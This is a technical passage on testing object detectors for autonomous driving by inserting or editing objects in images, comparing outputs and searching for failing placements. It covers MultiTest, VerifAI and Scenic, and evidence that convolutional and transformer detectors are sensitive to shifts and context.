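Suppose a detector finds three parked cars, A, B and C, in a road image, and the tester inserts a fourth between B and C without covering either. The detector finds the new car, and the tester leaves its box out of the comparison. Car A's box has not changed. Car B's box has shrunk from 80 × 50 pixels to 48 × 50, so the IoU of the old and new boxes is 2,400 / 4,000 = 0.60. Car C's box has stretched from 40 × 30 pixels to 90 × 30 and covers part of the new car, so its IoU is 1,200 / 2,700 = 0.44.

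| Car | Score before | Score after | IoU of old and new box | Limit 0.4 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 | match | match | match |
| B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.60 | match | match | no match |
| C | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.44 | match | no match | no match |
| AP | | | | 100% | 67% | 33% |

With an IoU limit of 0.4, the test reports no error. With the usual limit of 0.5, it reports that the detector has lost car C, and with KITTI's limit of 0.7 for cars, it reports that the detector has lost car B as well. Because the error count depends on the limit, as in ordinary scoring, a tester should look at some of the reported images to see whether cars disappeared or boxes only changed shape. A box that is too wide is usually a smaller problem for the vehicle than a missing box, although a car that seems to reach into the lane could make the vehicle brake.

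The AP criterion treats new false detections less strictly than lost cars. Suppose all three boxes stay where they were, but the detector adds a false "car" box at the roadside. If this box has a score of 0.60, it ranks above car C. Only three of the top four boxes are then correct, so AP falls to 92% and the test reports an error. If the false box has a score of 0.40, it ranks below all three cars. AP remains 100% because the detector has already found every car, and the test reports no error.

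If the stretched box around car C extended further, it might cover car C and the new car equally well, and the detector might return no separate box for the new car. The tester would then have to decide which car the box belongs to. If it belongs to car C, the detector has missed only the new car, and MetaOD ignores that miss. If it belongs to the new car, the detector has missed car C.

### When the first output is wrong

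The comparison treats the detector's first output as correct, though that output may contain errors. The table shows the effects of these errors.

| Original image | Edited image | Comparison of the two outputs | Comparison with a true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car found | Same car missed | Error | The edited image has a new miss |
| Car missed | Same car missed | No error | Both outputs are wrong |
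| Car missed | Same car found | Error if the new box ranks high enough | Only the first output is wrong |
| False box | No box | Error | Only the first output is wrong |
| False box | Same false box | No error | Both outputs are wrong |

A reported error shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. The second row matters most for finding blind spots. If a detector never finds dark cars at the far left of the road, it will miss a real one there both before and after the insertion, so the comparison will show no error. Only a check of the inserted object itself, or a human label, can reveal this fault.

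Duran, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems*, compared the results of such a test with human labels. The program they tested located people's joints, not cars, in 835 film frames, and their edits included blurring, rotating and recolouring the frames. Some frames failed both the metamorphic test and the comparison with labels, but each method also found failures that the other missed. A low count of metamorphic errors is therefore not evidence of high recall.

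### Detections close to the threshold

Car C's score fell from 0.55 to 0.52. If the tester keeps only boxes with scores of at least 0.5, a fall to 0.49 would have removed the box and produced an error. Almost any change to the image, such as a slight change in brightness, might lower the score that far. The detection of car C was already uncertain, so the tester would learn little from such an error beyond what the original score showed.

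Repeated attempts make this more likely. Suppose a detection close to the threshold has a 2% chance of disappearing after any small edit. If the tester tries 50 placements and the chances are independent, the probability that the detection disappears at least once is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A search for placements with errors will select these cases. This may explain some of the advantage of guided over random placement in MetaOD's pilot study, though objects placed close together may also be harder to detect.

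Duran and colleagues show that the number of frames that pass depends heavily on the tolerance. They applied up to 122 edits to each of 835 frames, some of them extreme. Only two frames passed every edit when a typical shift of more than 1% of the person's shoulder width counted as an error. That rose to 138 when the only errors counted were cases in which the program found a person in one version and nobody in the other. The acceptable error depends on what the program is for, so neither tolerance is correct in general.

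The image editor can also cause a lost box. *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026) uses almost the same comparison as MetaOD, but to grade image-editing programs. It runs a detector on the original and edited images and matches boxes of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5. If a box from the original has no match, it counts this as the editor's failure to preserve the object, whereas MetaOD counts it as a detector error. Each interpretation is reasonable for the kind of editing involved, since an editor that repaints the whole picture can damage a real car. A tester should therefore check for changes outside the inserted object, as *ReactBench-AD* does, before counting a lost box as a detector error.

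### Labels, margins and control edits

The simplest remedy for a wrong first output is to start from a labelled dataset such as KITTI. The existing cars do not move, so their labels remain valid after the insertion, and the new car's box is known from the insertion itself. The tester can therefore tell all the cases in the table apart without any new manual labelling. The labels need adjusting only where the new object hides an old one. MultiTest allows such overlaps and excludes any existing object that is more than 90% hidden.

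Labels make other relations possible. Tian, Ma and colleagues used them to separate an object from its background and then changed one or the other. The detection should remain when only the background changes and disappear when the object is removed. By this measure, more than 8.5% of the correct detections by ten detectors relied on features outside the object, with rates of up to 29.1% for individual models. A comparison after an insertion would not reveal this, because the background that supports the detection is still there. Images in the team's COCO test set contained 7.3 objects on average, and the team had to change them one at a time. If a program removes all the dogs in a picture at once, nobody can tell which removal affected which box.

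Margins deal with detections close to the threshold. MultiTest counts an error only if the detector's confidence is above 0.5. A tester could also use two thresholds, such as checking only objects that score at least 0.6 in the original image and reporting a loss only if the score falls below 0.4. The test would then exclude car C. But distant and half-hidden cars often have low scores too, so a wide margin removes many of the objects most likely to expose a weakness.

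DeepTest also needed margins for steering angles. A strongly rotated road image may call for a different angle, so DeepTest reported errors only for changes that should hardly affect the correct angle, such as small rotations, rain and fog. With one setting of its tolerances, it reported 330 errors for the simple changes. The team then checked the reported errors by hand and still found false alarms.

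A control shows how often the output changes for reasons unrelated to the inserted object. The simplest control is to run the detector twice on the same image, as Duran and colleagues did with their program. If the outputs differ, the program behaves randomly, and this randomness will cause some of the reported errors. Other controls imitate the editing without adding a recognisable object. For example, Mütze and colleagues painted plain ovals into some images and repainted regions of others without adding an object.

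Replacing an object with another view of itself is also close to a control. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting* did this with MObI, the inpainting method described earlier, and shows one scene in which the detector found the repainted object and the boxes of the other objects hardly moved. This example shows that an edit can leave the rest of the output nearly unchanged, but not how often that happens.

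To use a control, the tester needs to count errors the same way for both kinds of edit. Suppose a detector loses an existing car in 13 of 100 images with an inserted car, and in 9 of the same images with a plain patch there instead. The inserted car then accounts for a net increase of only four failures, and the other nine reflect how easily any edit disturbs the detector. If the plain patch causes no losses, all 13 failures depend on something the inserted car has and the patch lacks.

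## How are the placements that cause errors found?

Because a program can check each edited image, a tester can try thousands of placements. But even three adjustable quantities allow more combinations than anyone can render, so the tester has to choose which ones to try. One approach spreads the placements evenly so that no large part of the modification space goes untested. Another uses the results so far to choose the next placement, to try to find failures sooner. Dreossi and colleagues built both approaches into the tool they used in their 2017 study.

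### Spreading the placements evenly

In the test loop of Dreossi and colleagues, the program picks a point in the modification space, generates the image for that point, runs the detector on it, and stores the point, the image and the output. It repeats this until it meets a stopping condition, such as the first failure or a fixed number of images. How much the tester learns depends mainly on how the program picks the points.

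A grid is a simple way to sample the three quantities varied in 2017 (position across the road, depth and contrast). Ten values of each give 1,000 images, but only 100 different positions on the road, each repeated at ten contrasts. If contrast doesn't affect detection, nine tenths of the images are redundant. Random points avoid this repetition but leave gaps. If 1,000 points fall at random in a space divided into 1,000 equal cells, about 370 cells will stay empty while some others receive three or four points.

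Low-discrepancy sequences fill the space more evenly. The discrepancy of a box-shaped part of the space is the difference between its share of the points and its share of the volume. A box with a tenth of the volume should contain about 100 of 1,000 points. If it contains 130, its discrepancy is 0.03. A sequence has low discrepancy if this difference is small for every box.

The 2017 experiment used the Halton sequence, which needs only simple arithmetic. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, explain how it works. The program numbers the points 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each coordinate, it writes the point's number in a prime base, reverses the digits and puts them after the point, as in a decimal fraction. Each dimension uses a different prime. The first four points in bases 2 and 3 are:

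| Point | Base 2 | Reversed | First coordinate | Base 3 | Reversed | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 | 3/4 | 10 | 0.01 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 1/8 | 11 | 0.11 | 4/9 |

The first coordinate of a Halton sequence splits the range into halves, then quarters, then eighths, so new points keep landing in the gaps between old ones. A third dimension would use base 5 and start with 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. The sequence covers the space fairly evenly whenever the tester stops, whereas a grid requires the tester to fix the spacing in advance.

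Dreossi and colleagues generated their 1,000 images this way and tested SqueezeDet, a network designed for driving, and YOLO, a general-purpose detector. For each image, they plotted the detector's confidence and the IoU of its box at the car's position on the road. SqueezeDet had high confidence and accuracy over most of the road, but had a cluster of poor results for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO's confidence and IoU fell as the car moved further away, and its weak region was on the far left.

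The team limits these findings to this one car and background, and notes that a full comparison of the two networks would need many combinations of car and background. Because there was only one background, a car in SqueezeDet's weak region always had the same verge and trees around it, and these, rather than the car's position, may have caused the poor results. A tester could check this by mirroring the background but not the car. If the weak region changed sides, the scenery would be responsible. The published plots also leave out contrast, the third dimension, so they do not show whether the poor results came mainly from pale pictures.

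### Using earlier results to choose the next placement

Even coverage spends most of its images on placements that the detector handles well. The 2017 tool therefore also offers a search for low scores, based on a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts the detector's score at untested points from the scores at tested ones. It assumes that nearby points have similar scores. Each prediction comes with an uncertainty, which is small near tested points and larger elsewhere. The program then tests the point u that minimises

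μ(u) − √β × σ(u)

Here μ(u) is the predicted score, σ(u) is the standard deviation of that prediction, and β is a constant that the tester sets. The formula selects the point where the score could plausibly be lowest, either because the predicted score is low or because the prediction is very uncertain.

Suppose a detector's scores average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The program has tested one placement, which scored 0.50, or 0.30 below average. Candidate A is close to that placement, and the model assumes a correlation of 0.9 between their scores. Candidate B is far away, with a correlation of 0.1. Ignoring measurement noise, the model gives:

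- for A, μ = 0.80 − 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.53 and σ = 0.20 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.087
- for B, μ = 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.77 and σ = 0.20 × √(1 − 0.1²) = 0.199

With √β = 1, the formula gives 0.44 for A and 0.57 for B, so the program tests A. With √β = 3, it gives 0.27 for A and 0.17 for B, so the program tests B. Increasing the multiplier √β shifts the search from the area around a known weak spot to unexplored parts of the space. After each test, the program adds the new score to the model and recalculates.

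The 2017 paper reports no results from this search. The search assumes that nearby points have similar scores, which may cause problems. A detector's score drops abruptly to zero when its box disappears, and a smooth model can miss a narrow region of failures surrounded by good results.

MultiTest, the tool for camera and lidar data by Gao and colleagues, uses a simpler guided search. In the notation used earlier for MetaOD, its metamorphic relation adds the new object's true box to the expected output:

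D(x + o) ≈ D(x) ∪ {true box of o}

Checking this relation gives only a pass or a fail, which is too little to guide a search, so MultiTest also calculates a fitness score from three kinds of error:

- Each missed object adds 1 − d/d_max, where d is its distance from the lidar and d_max is the lidar's maximum range. An object counts as missed only if no detected box overlaps it at all.
- Each false detection adds the same expression multiplied by the detector's confidence.
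- The least accurate of the remaining boxes adds 1 − IoU.

The first sum has a weight of 0.5 and the other two parts 0.25 each. With a range of 100 m, missing a car 10 m away adds 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the score, while missing one 80 m away adds 0.10. A false detection 10 m away with a confidence of 0.6 adds about 0.14. Misses of nearby objects count most because they are the most likely to lead to a collision.

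The search starts from a recorded image and lidar scan, and works as follows:

1. MultiTest picks one of 1,674 car models at random and a random position on the road. A segmentation network marks the road in the lidar scan, and the program rejects positions where the new car would collide with an existing object.
2. It inserts the car into both recordings, runs the detector and calculates the fitness score.
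3. If the score has risen, it keeps the edited scene and adds the next car to it. Otherwise it discards the edit.
4. It makes up to five attempts for each car and inserts up to three cars.

Gao and colleagues compared this search with random placement on 200 KITTI scenes. They tested three systems that combine camera and lidar, one that uses only lidar and one that uses only the camera. The table gives averages over the four systems that produce 3D boxes and the four that produce 2D boxes in the image.

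| | Random placement | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of AP in 3D, in points | 9.0 | 22.8 |
| Loss of AP in 2D, in points | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| Missed objects in 3D | 72 | 108 |
| Missed objects in 2D | 56 | 80 |
| False detections in 3D | 45 | 50 |

Guided search increased the number of misses by almost half, but the number of 3D false detections by only about a ninth. This is consistent with the fitness score, which gives misses the most weight. The benefit also differed between systems. For one, random placement lowered 3D AP by 0.5 points, while guided search lowered it by 10.3.

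The comparison counts errors in the finished scenes but leaves out the detector runs needed to produce them, and guided search can need many. In a separate trial on 50 scenes, MultiTest tried to insert between one and six cars, with up to ten attempts per car. For the fusion system EPNet, it inserted one car in 70% of the scenes, after 1.5 attempts on average. It inserted three cars in 28% of the scenes, after 17 attempts, and six cars in 12%, after 53. A tester with a slow renderer would therefore want to compare how many errors each method finds with the same number of images.

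### Steering an image generator with the detector's loss

MultiTest and the Gaussian-process search need only the detector's output. A tester with access to the network can also calculate how a small change to the input would affect the detector's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems* (Zarei, Jutras and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to steer a diffusion model. Its framework, AUTHENTICATION, keeps a real car in the picture and repaints everything around it.

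A segmentation network first outlines the car. The diffusion model then fills the rest of the picture according to a text prompt, such as an autumn scene with foggy skies. At each denoising step, the program changes the noise ε in the direction that increases the loss:

ε_new = ε + α × (∂L/∂z) × (∂z/∂ε)

L is the detector's loss, z is the partly denoised picture in the model's internal form, and α is the step size. The two derivatives together show how the loss changes with the noise. The prompt still describes the scene, so the search is for a version of that scene in which the detector fails.

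The detector made an error on 6.58% of the generated images, by missing the vehicle, assigning it to the wrong class or reporting an object that was not there. There is no error rate for unsteered images from the same prompts, so it is unclear how many of these errors are due to the steering. Fog and rain alone might have caused some of them.

The altered images were not always realistic. Some contained uneven road markings or unnatural objects, and a car photographed in daylight kept its daylight colours in a night scene. However, by several similarity measures, the images that caused errors were at least as similar to the original photograph as the others, so the errors probably did not come only from the most heavily altered images. In the examples that Zarei and colleagues show, the detector still failed after they recoloured the car or turned the still image into a short video.

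A failure found this way also has no coordinates. MultiTest can report that a detector missed a certain car at a certain distance, but AUTHENTICATION produces a picture and the prompt used to generate it, so someone still has to work out which feature of the picture caused the error.

### Searching for errors that lead to a collision

An error matters less if the vehicle would stop in time anyway. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia therefore limit the search to conditions in which an error could cause a collision. Their method is a form of falsification, which means searching for a case that breaks a stated requirement. It is compositional because it analyses the vehicle and the neural network separately before combining the results.

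Their main example is a simulated emergency braking system approaching a stationary car. The requirement is that the distance between the two never falls to zero. Radar measures distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, the system depends on an image classifier, a network that reports whether a picture contains a car but draws no box around it. The analysis has four steps:

1. The program simulates starting speeds up to 40 mph and starting distances up to 60 m with a perfect classifier, and records which combinations end in a collision.
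2. It repeats the simulations with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. It selects the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier but lead to a collision with the wrong one. These form the region of uncertainty, where the classifier's answer decides the outcome.
4. It looks for misclassified pictures in this region and runs the complete simulation with the real classifier.

To find such pictures, the team edited a desert road scene, varying the car's position, distance and brightness over 1,000 evenly spread points. They interpolated between the results to map weak regions. AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, often missed a car in the middle of the road but recognised it in either lane. In the simulation, a vehicle that started at 27 mph, 45 m from a stationary car in the middle of the road, hit it. The vehicle stopped in time from the same speed and distance when the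 team moved the car to the side.

Some errors had no effect. At 25 mph, misclassifying a car 40 m ahead led to a collision, but misclassifying one 45 m ahead did not. A newer classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away, although it classified similar pictures correctly. This miss had no effect because the system used radar at that distance.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) extends this kind of search to more complex scenes. Its toolkit uses Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes, introduced in *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018). A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, from which a simulator can draw as many examples as the tester wants. One line can place a car 20 to 40 m ahead and up to 10 m to either side. Another can require the car to be fully visible, and the program then discards draws that break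 this rule. In an example from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a program for dense traffic specifies how the gaps between cars vary but lets the location be any three-lane road in a city. A later version of the language, described in *Scenic* (2020), also covers how vehicles and other road users behave over time.

VerifAI draws scenes from such a program, simulates the drive and calculates how close the vehicle came to breaking a requirement. It offers Halton and random sampling, as well as guided methods that use this result to choose the next scene. One guided method is Bayesian optimisation, which includes the Gaussian-process search. Another is the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the worst results.

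In one simulated example, a vehicle had to steer around a broken-down car with traffic cones in front of it. The search varied the positions and directions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the vehicle's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange. The vehicle then changed lanes too late and crashed. A search that varied only the positions of the cones could not have found this failure.

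### From scattered failures to a described region

An engineer cannot tell what to fix from a single failure. The orange car might cause an error only in one position, or any large orange surface behind a cone might cause one. To work out which conditions cause failures, a tester can vary the conditions around one failure or look for a pattern across many.

Fremont and colleagues started from one failure. In a picture from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, SqueezeDet had drawn three boxes for a single car seen from behind at a slight angle. They wrote Scenic programs that kept some features of the scene and varied others, and generated 150 images from each. These are some of the results:

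| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| Position, with the same apparent viewing angle | 58.9% |
| Position close to the camera, with the same apparent viewing angle | 52.4% |

The network almost always found the car, with recall above 98% throughout, but it added false boxes. Changing the background left the fault in place, while changing the car's model and colour removed much of it. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car model, a short distance and the viewing angle all contributed. The result for model and colour is clear, but the evidence for distance and viewing angle is weaker, because precision differed by 6.5 and 8.6 points respectively, and differences of this size could be due to chance with 150 images per program.

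When there are many results, a program can search them for patterns in the errors. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) generated scenes from Scenic programs and recorded the features of each one, including the weather, the time of day, and the cars' models, colours, headings and positions. They labelled each image correct or incorrect by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, using a threshold of 0.8. They then used a decision tree to split the images by one feature at a time, with each split chosen to best separate correct from incorrect results. Each path through the tree is a rule that people can read. They also tried anchors, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to predict one kind of result.

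In one scenario, the detector's output was incorrect for 34.7% of all images and for 87.2% of the images that satisfied the best rule for failures. The rule specified part of the game's map, a distance of at most 8.84 m and a particular car model. The team could add such a rule to the Scenic program and generate as many new images satisfying it as they needed. The map coordinate is less useful outside the game because it does not show whether the road surface, the buildings or something else at that location caused the errors.

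Rules need to be checked on new images because some will fit the old ones by chance. Suppose a detector fails on 10% of images, regardless of their features, and a program tries 100 different rules that each select ten images. About one of those rules will select at least four failures by luck alone. On new images selected by that rule, the failure rate would fall to 10%. In a real blind spot, the detector would still fail more often than elsewhere.

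VerifAI records its failures in an error table, with a row for each failure and a column for each feature. For ordered features, such as distance, it finds the directions in which the failures vary most. For unordered features, such as car model, it lists the values that occur most often. An earlier paper, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), describes how such a table can also guide the sampling of new images. But a value that is frequent among the failures doesn't necessarily cause them. If half the failures involve red cars, the tester also needs to know what share of the successes involve red cars.

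For pictures without coordinates, Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, heat maps of the areas that had most influenced the detector and asked it to explain the errors. Its captions described the pictures well but tended to report problems that did not exist. For car images without detection errors, the captions correctly left out the possible errors only 17% of the time. The team's own inspection was more useful and showed that missed cars were common in low-contrast scenes with fog or rain.

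### What a search can claim

Testers can use random placements to estimate an upper limit on a detector's failure rate. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 independent placements at random and the detector handles all of them. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, this would happen with probability 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. When there are no failures, this limit is about three divided by the number of samples, so 10,000 samples would lower it to about 0.03%.

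This calculation does not apply directly to Halton points, because they follow a fixed pattern and are not drawn independently. They often show a large weak region more accurately than random points do, but a run without failures does not give the same guarantee.

Guided search does not give a detector's failure rate. Suppose a detector fails in 1% of the modification space. A random sample of 1,000 placements would contain about ten failures. A guided search might find the failing region after 100 images, test the remaining 900 in and around it, and return 450 failures. The detector would then have failed in 45% of the tests, but that figure would reflect the search more than the detector. The failures may also be near copies of one another. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues recommend unguided sampling for a varied set of images and guided sampling for quickly finding similar failures. A guided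 search that finds no failures does not put a simple bound on the failure rate either, because it may have settled in the wrong part of the space.

Guided search is most appealing when a scene has many adjustable quantities. Suppose a weak region covers a tenth of the range of each quantity. With three quantities, the region takes up a thousandth of the space, and about 3,000 random samples give a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. With six, it takes up a millionth of the space, and a 95% chance requires about three million samples. A guided search can need far fewer, but only if the detector's score starts to fall near the region, because the search uses that drop to decide where to sample next.

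Even a properly measured failure rate holds only for the way the tester sampled placements. Suppose a detector always finds cars up to 40 m away and always misses those between 40 and 100 m. It fails in 67% of the tests if the tester spreads placements evenly along the road from 10 to 100 m, but in only 17% if the tester spreads them evenly in the image over the same range, which favours near positions.

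To estimate an error rate for real traffic, the tester would have to weight each placement by how often it occurs there. Scenic allows this for the features it can vary. Fremont and colleagues chose the colours of their cars according to real statistics on how common each colour is. But no weighting can account for conditions that the modification space leaves out, such as a dirty lens or a vehicle type the tester has no model for.

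## What have the tests shown about convolutional detectors?

Much of the evidence about convolutional detectors comes from everyday photographs rather than road scenes. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room, moved it step by step and ran a version of Faster R-CNN on each edited image. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. Elsewhere in the picture, it stopped detecting a cup and a book and changed a chair's label to couch. Tests from 2025 and 2026 have found some of these effects in current detectors, but the other effects have not been tested in them.

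### Detection depends on position

Rosenfeld and colleagues produced more examples from random pairs of COCO photographs. A program copied an object from one photograph into the other and moved it in steps of 10 pixels, which typically gave about a thousand edited images per pair. The team ran five detectors on these images, ranked the results by how many new object classes appeared, and published examples from the top. Because of this selection, the published examples show how strange the errors can be but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

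The network's output did not always move with the pasted object, even though the object's pixels and the network's filters were the same at every position. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, attribute this failure to downsampling, in which most networks save computation by discarding part of their intermediate results at several stages, for example by keeping only every second value.

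Suppose a filter responds with 1 when a headlight is exactly at its centre and with 0 otherwise, and the network keeps only even-numbered positions. The network keeps the response to a headlight at pixel 100 but loses the response to one at pixel 101. If the filter responded more broadly, with 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at three neighbouring positions, the network would keep a single 1 for the headlight at pixel 100 and two values of 0.5 for the one at pixel 101, so the total would be the same. In general, a signal must be smooth enough for the spacing of the values that the network keeps, and the filters in deep networks often respond too sharply. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks in the study, reduces the resolution by a factor of 60. Its final responses are certain to move exactly with the image only when the image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels in both directions, which is true of one in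 3,600 possible shifts.

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect in six image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs for each. When they shrank the photographs and embedded them in a black frame, a one-pixel shift changed the most likely class in up to about 30% of cases. With ordinary crops, the rate was between 5% and 14% for three of the network designs. These networks were trained on randomly placed crops, but that seems to help only with images similar to the training images.

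Detectors have the same weakness. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, made four versions of every image in COCO's validation set, shifted by at most one pixel in each direction. They then selected the best or the worst version of each image and calculated the AP at an IoU limit of 0.5:

| Detector | AP with the worst shifts | AP with the best shifts | Difference in points |
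|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

These are extremes, because no camera would deliver the worst version every time. The AP on the original images was about halfway between them.

Downsampling explains part of the difference. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) proposes smoothing the intermediate results before discarding any. When Manfredi and Wang did this, the differences for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN shrank by about 30%. A network can also learn positions in the image from the zeros added around its border. Position is useful in photographs, where the subject is usually near the centre and the sky is at the top. On aerial images, where objects have no usual place, the difference fell from 8.1 to 5.8 points for CenterNet but by less than a point for the other two detectors.

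A moving car's image soon reaches another pixel, so on the road one-pixel effects should mostly cause isolated misses, which a tracker can fill in. They are less likely to explain weak regions as large as those Dreossi and colleagues found for SqueezeDet and YOLO.

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested larger movements in *ContextShift*. They cut one object out of a COCO photograph, filled the hole with an inpainting network, and put the object back elsewhere in the picture, at an angle or at a smaller size. In another test, they replaced the background with a different photograph. The table shows how much more often each detector missed the edited object than the same object in the original image. Faster R-CNN and YOLO26M are mainly convolutional, and the other three use transformers.

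| Detector | Moved | Rotated | Shrunk | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +41% | +147% | +168% | +227% |
| YOLO26M | 0% | +87% | +119% | +159% |
| Deformable DETR | +9% | +62% | +41% | +90% |
| D-FINE | +21% | +87% | +79% | +152% |
| RF-DETR | +12% | +84% | +123% | +184% |

Each percentage increase depends on how many objects the detector missed at the start, so the percentages can't be used to rank the detectors. If one detector goes from 10 misses to 20 and another from 30 to 40, both miss ten more objects, but the increases are 100% and 33%.

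Moving an object had no effect on YOLO26M and a fairly small effect on the transformers, while shrinking it had a much larger effect on every detector. In the 2017 road images, the car became smaller as it moved away, so YOLO's poor results at a distance may have been due more to the car's size than to its position. *ContextShift* did not test one-pixel shifts, so its results don't show whether current detectors are as sensitive to them as those of 2020 were.

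### A new object changes the detection of others

To measure how often a pasted object affects the rest of the picture, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 images and moved an object across each in steps of five pixels. They matched the detector's boxes before and after the insertion, allowing matches only within a class, and calculated

S = (sum of the IoUs of the matched boxes) / max(n_after − 1, n_before)

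n_before and n_after are the numbers of boxes before and after the object is pasted in, and the subtraction allows for a box on the pasted object. S is 1 if every original box has an identical match after pasting, and falls if boxes move, disappear or appear. A placement counted as affecting the other detections if S fell below a threshold.

| Placements included | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.95 |
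|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% |
| No original box more than 20% covered | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% |
| No original box covered at all | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object altered other detections in 20.6% of placements. Most of these changes occurred because the pasted object covered other objects, since the share fell to 4.5% when it covered none of the original boxes. Ignoring class names reduced the 20.6% to 15.9%, so most of the changes affected the boxes and not just their labels.

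It is not entirely clear what the threshold applies to. The paper's text compares it with S, an average over the picture, but a caption describes it as the minimum overlap for each pair of boxes. If it applies to S, a picture with ten objects would not count as affected at 0.5 when one object vanished, because S would still be 0.9, and the 4.5% would leave out many lost objects. The sample is also small, and neighbouring placements in one image are nearly identical. But MetaOD later found the same kind of change in eight other detectors, also using inserted objects that did not cover existing ones.

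An object can influence a box that it does not touch because each value in a deep layer depends on a wide patch of the image, called its receptive field. In a network with five layers of 3 × 3 filters, each of which halves the resolution, the patch grows from 3 pixels across in the first layer to 63 in the fifth. The car in the earlier example was 27 pixels high at 40 m, so even in this small network, the values that describe it would also depend on the road and on anything next to the car. Detectors have many more layers and wider receptive fields.

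Non-maximum suppression is another possible mechanism. Suppose a detector produces four "car" boxes, A to D from left to right, along a row of parked cars. The boxes are all the same height and 100 pixels wide, and each starts 30 pixels to the right of the previous one. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 70/130 = 0.54, and boxes two places apart have an IoU of 40/140 = 0.29. The detector starts with the most confident box and deletes any others whose IoU with it exceeds 0.5. The tester then inserts a bollard that covers only the first 25 pixels of box A, and A's score falls from 0.90 to 0.40.

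| Box | Pixels | Score before | Result before | Score after | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–100 | 0.90 | kept | 0.40 | deleted by B |
| B | 30–130 | 0.70 | deleted by A | 0.70 | kept |
| C | 60–160 | 0.60 | kept | 0.60 | deleted by B |
| D | 90–190 | 0.50 | deleted by C | 0.50 | kept |

When the bollard covers part of box A, box B appears. B then suppresses C, so D appears too, although D starts 65 pixels beyond the bollard and its score has not changed. The detector still returns two boxes, but neither matches an original box at KITTI's IoU threshold of 0.7.

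Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested such chains but did not test for them. A tester could check by saving the boxes before non-maximum suppression. If a lost box is still there with its old score, suppression removed it, but if its score has fallen, the new object affected the network itself. Suppression cannot be the general explanation for sensitivity to position or background, because detectors without it are sensitive too. CenterNet, which uses a simpler selection of local peaks instead, was the most sensitive detector in Manfredi and Wang's test. YOLO26M and the three transformers also have no suppression step, and they still missed many objects on new backgrounds.

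*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of removing objects rather than inserting them. The team used drone images from Glacier Bay in Alaska and YOLOv9, a convolutional detector that they had trained to find harbour seals. A diffusion model replaced seals with ice or water. In some images, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in another. The paper shows one example and gives no count, so the frequency is unknown. The study also had no control in which the diffusion model repainted a patch without removing a seal. Non-maximum suppression does not change scores, so it could explain the rise only if it had deleted the neighbouring seal's highest-scoring box before the edit. Overlapping receptive fields seem a simpler explanation.

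This effect remains largely untested in the newest detectors. The whole-image results in *ContextShift* include the edited object, so they do not show how often detectors stopped detecting its neighbours. Transformers combine information from distant parts of an image, so an inserted object could affect other boxes, but measuring how often that happens would require repeating the 2018 scan.

### Surroundings influence the class

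In one of the 2018 tests, YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat a zebra. Rosenfeld and colleagues altered the picture in three steps to find out why:

1. They blanked everything outside the detector's box. The label was still "zebra".
2. They also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat. The label changed to "cat".
3. They filled the area outside the box with random noise. The label changed to "dog".

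The second step corrected the error, which shows that the background inside the box had contributed to it. The third step shows that pixels outside the box could also change the class. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this feature interference and suspect that it causes most of the effects they saw. The evidence is weak because it comes from one cat and because blank or noisy surroundings are unlike anything in the training images.

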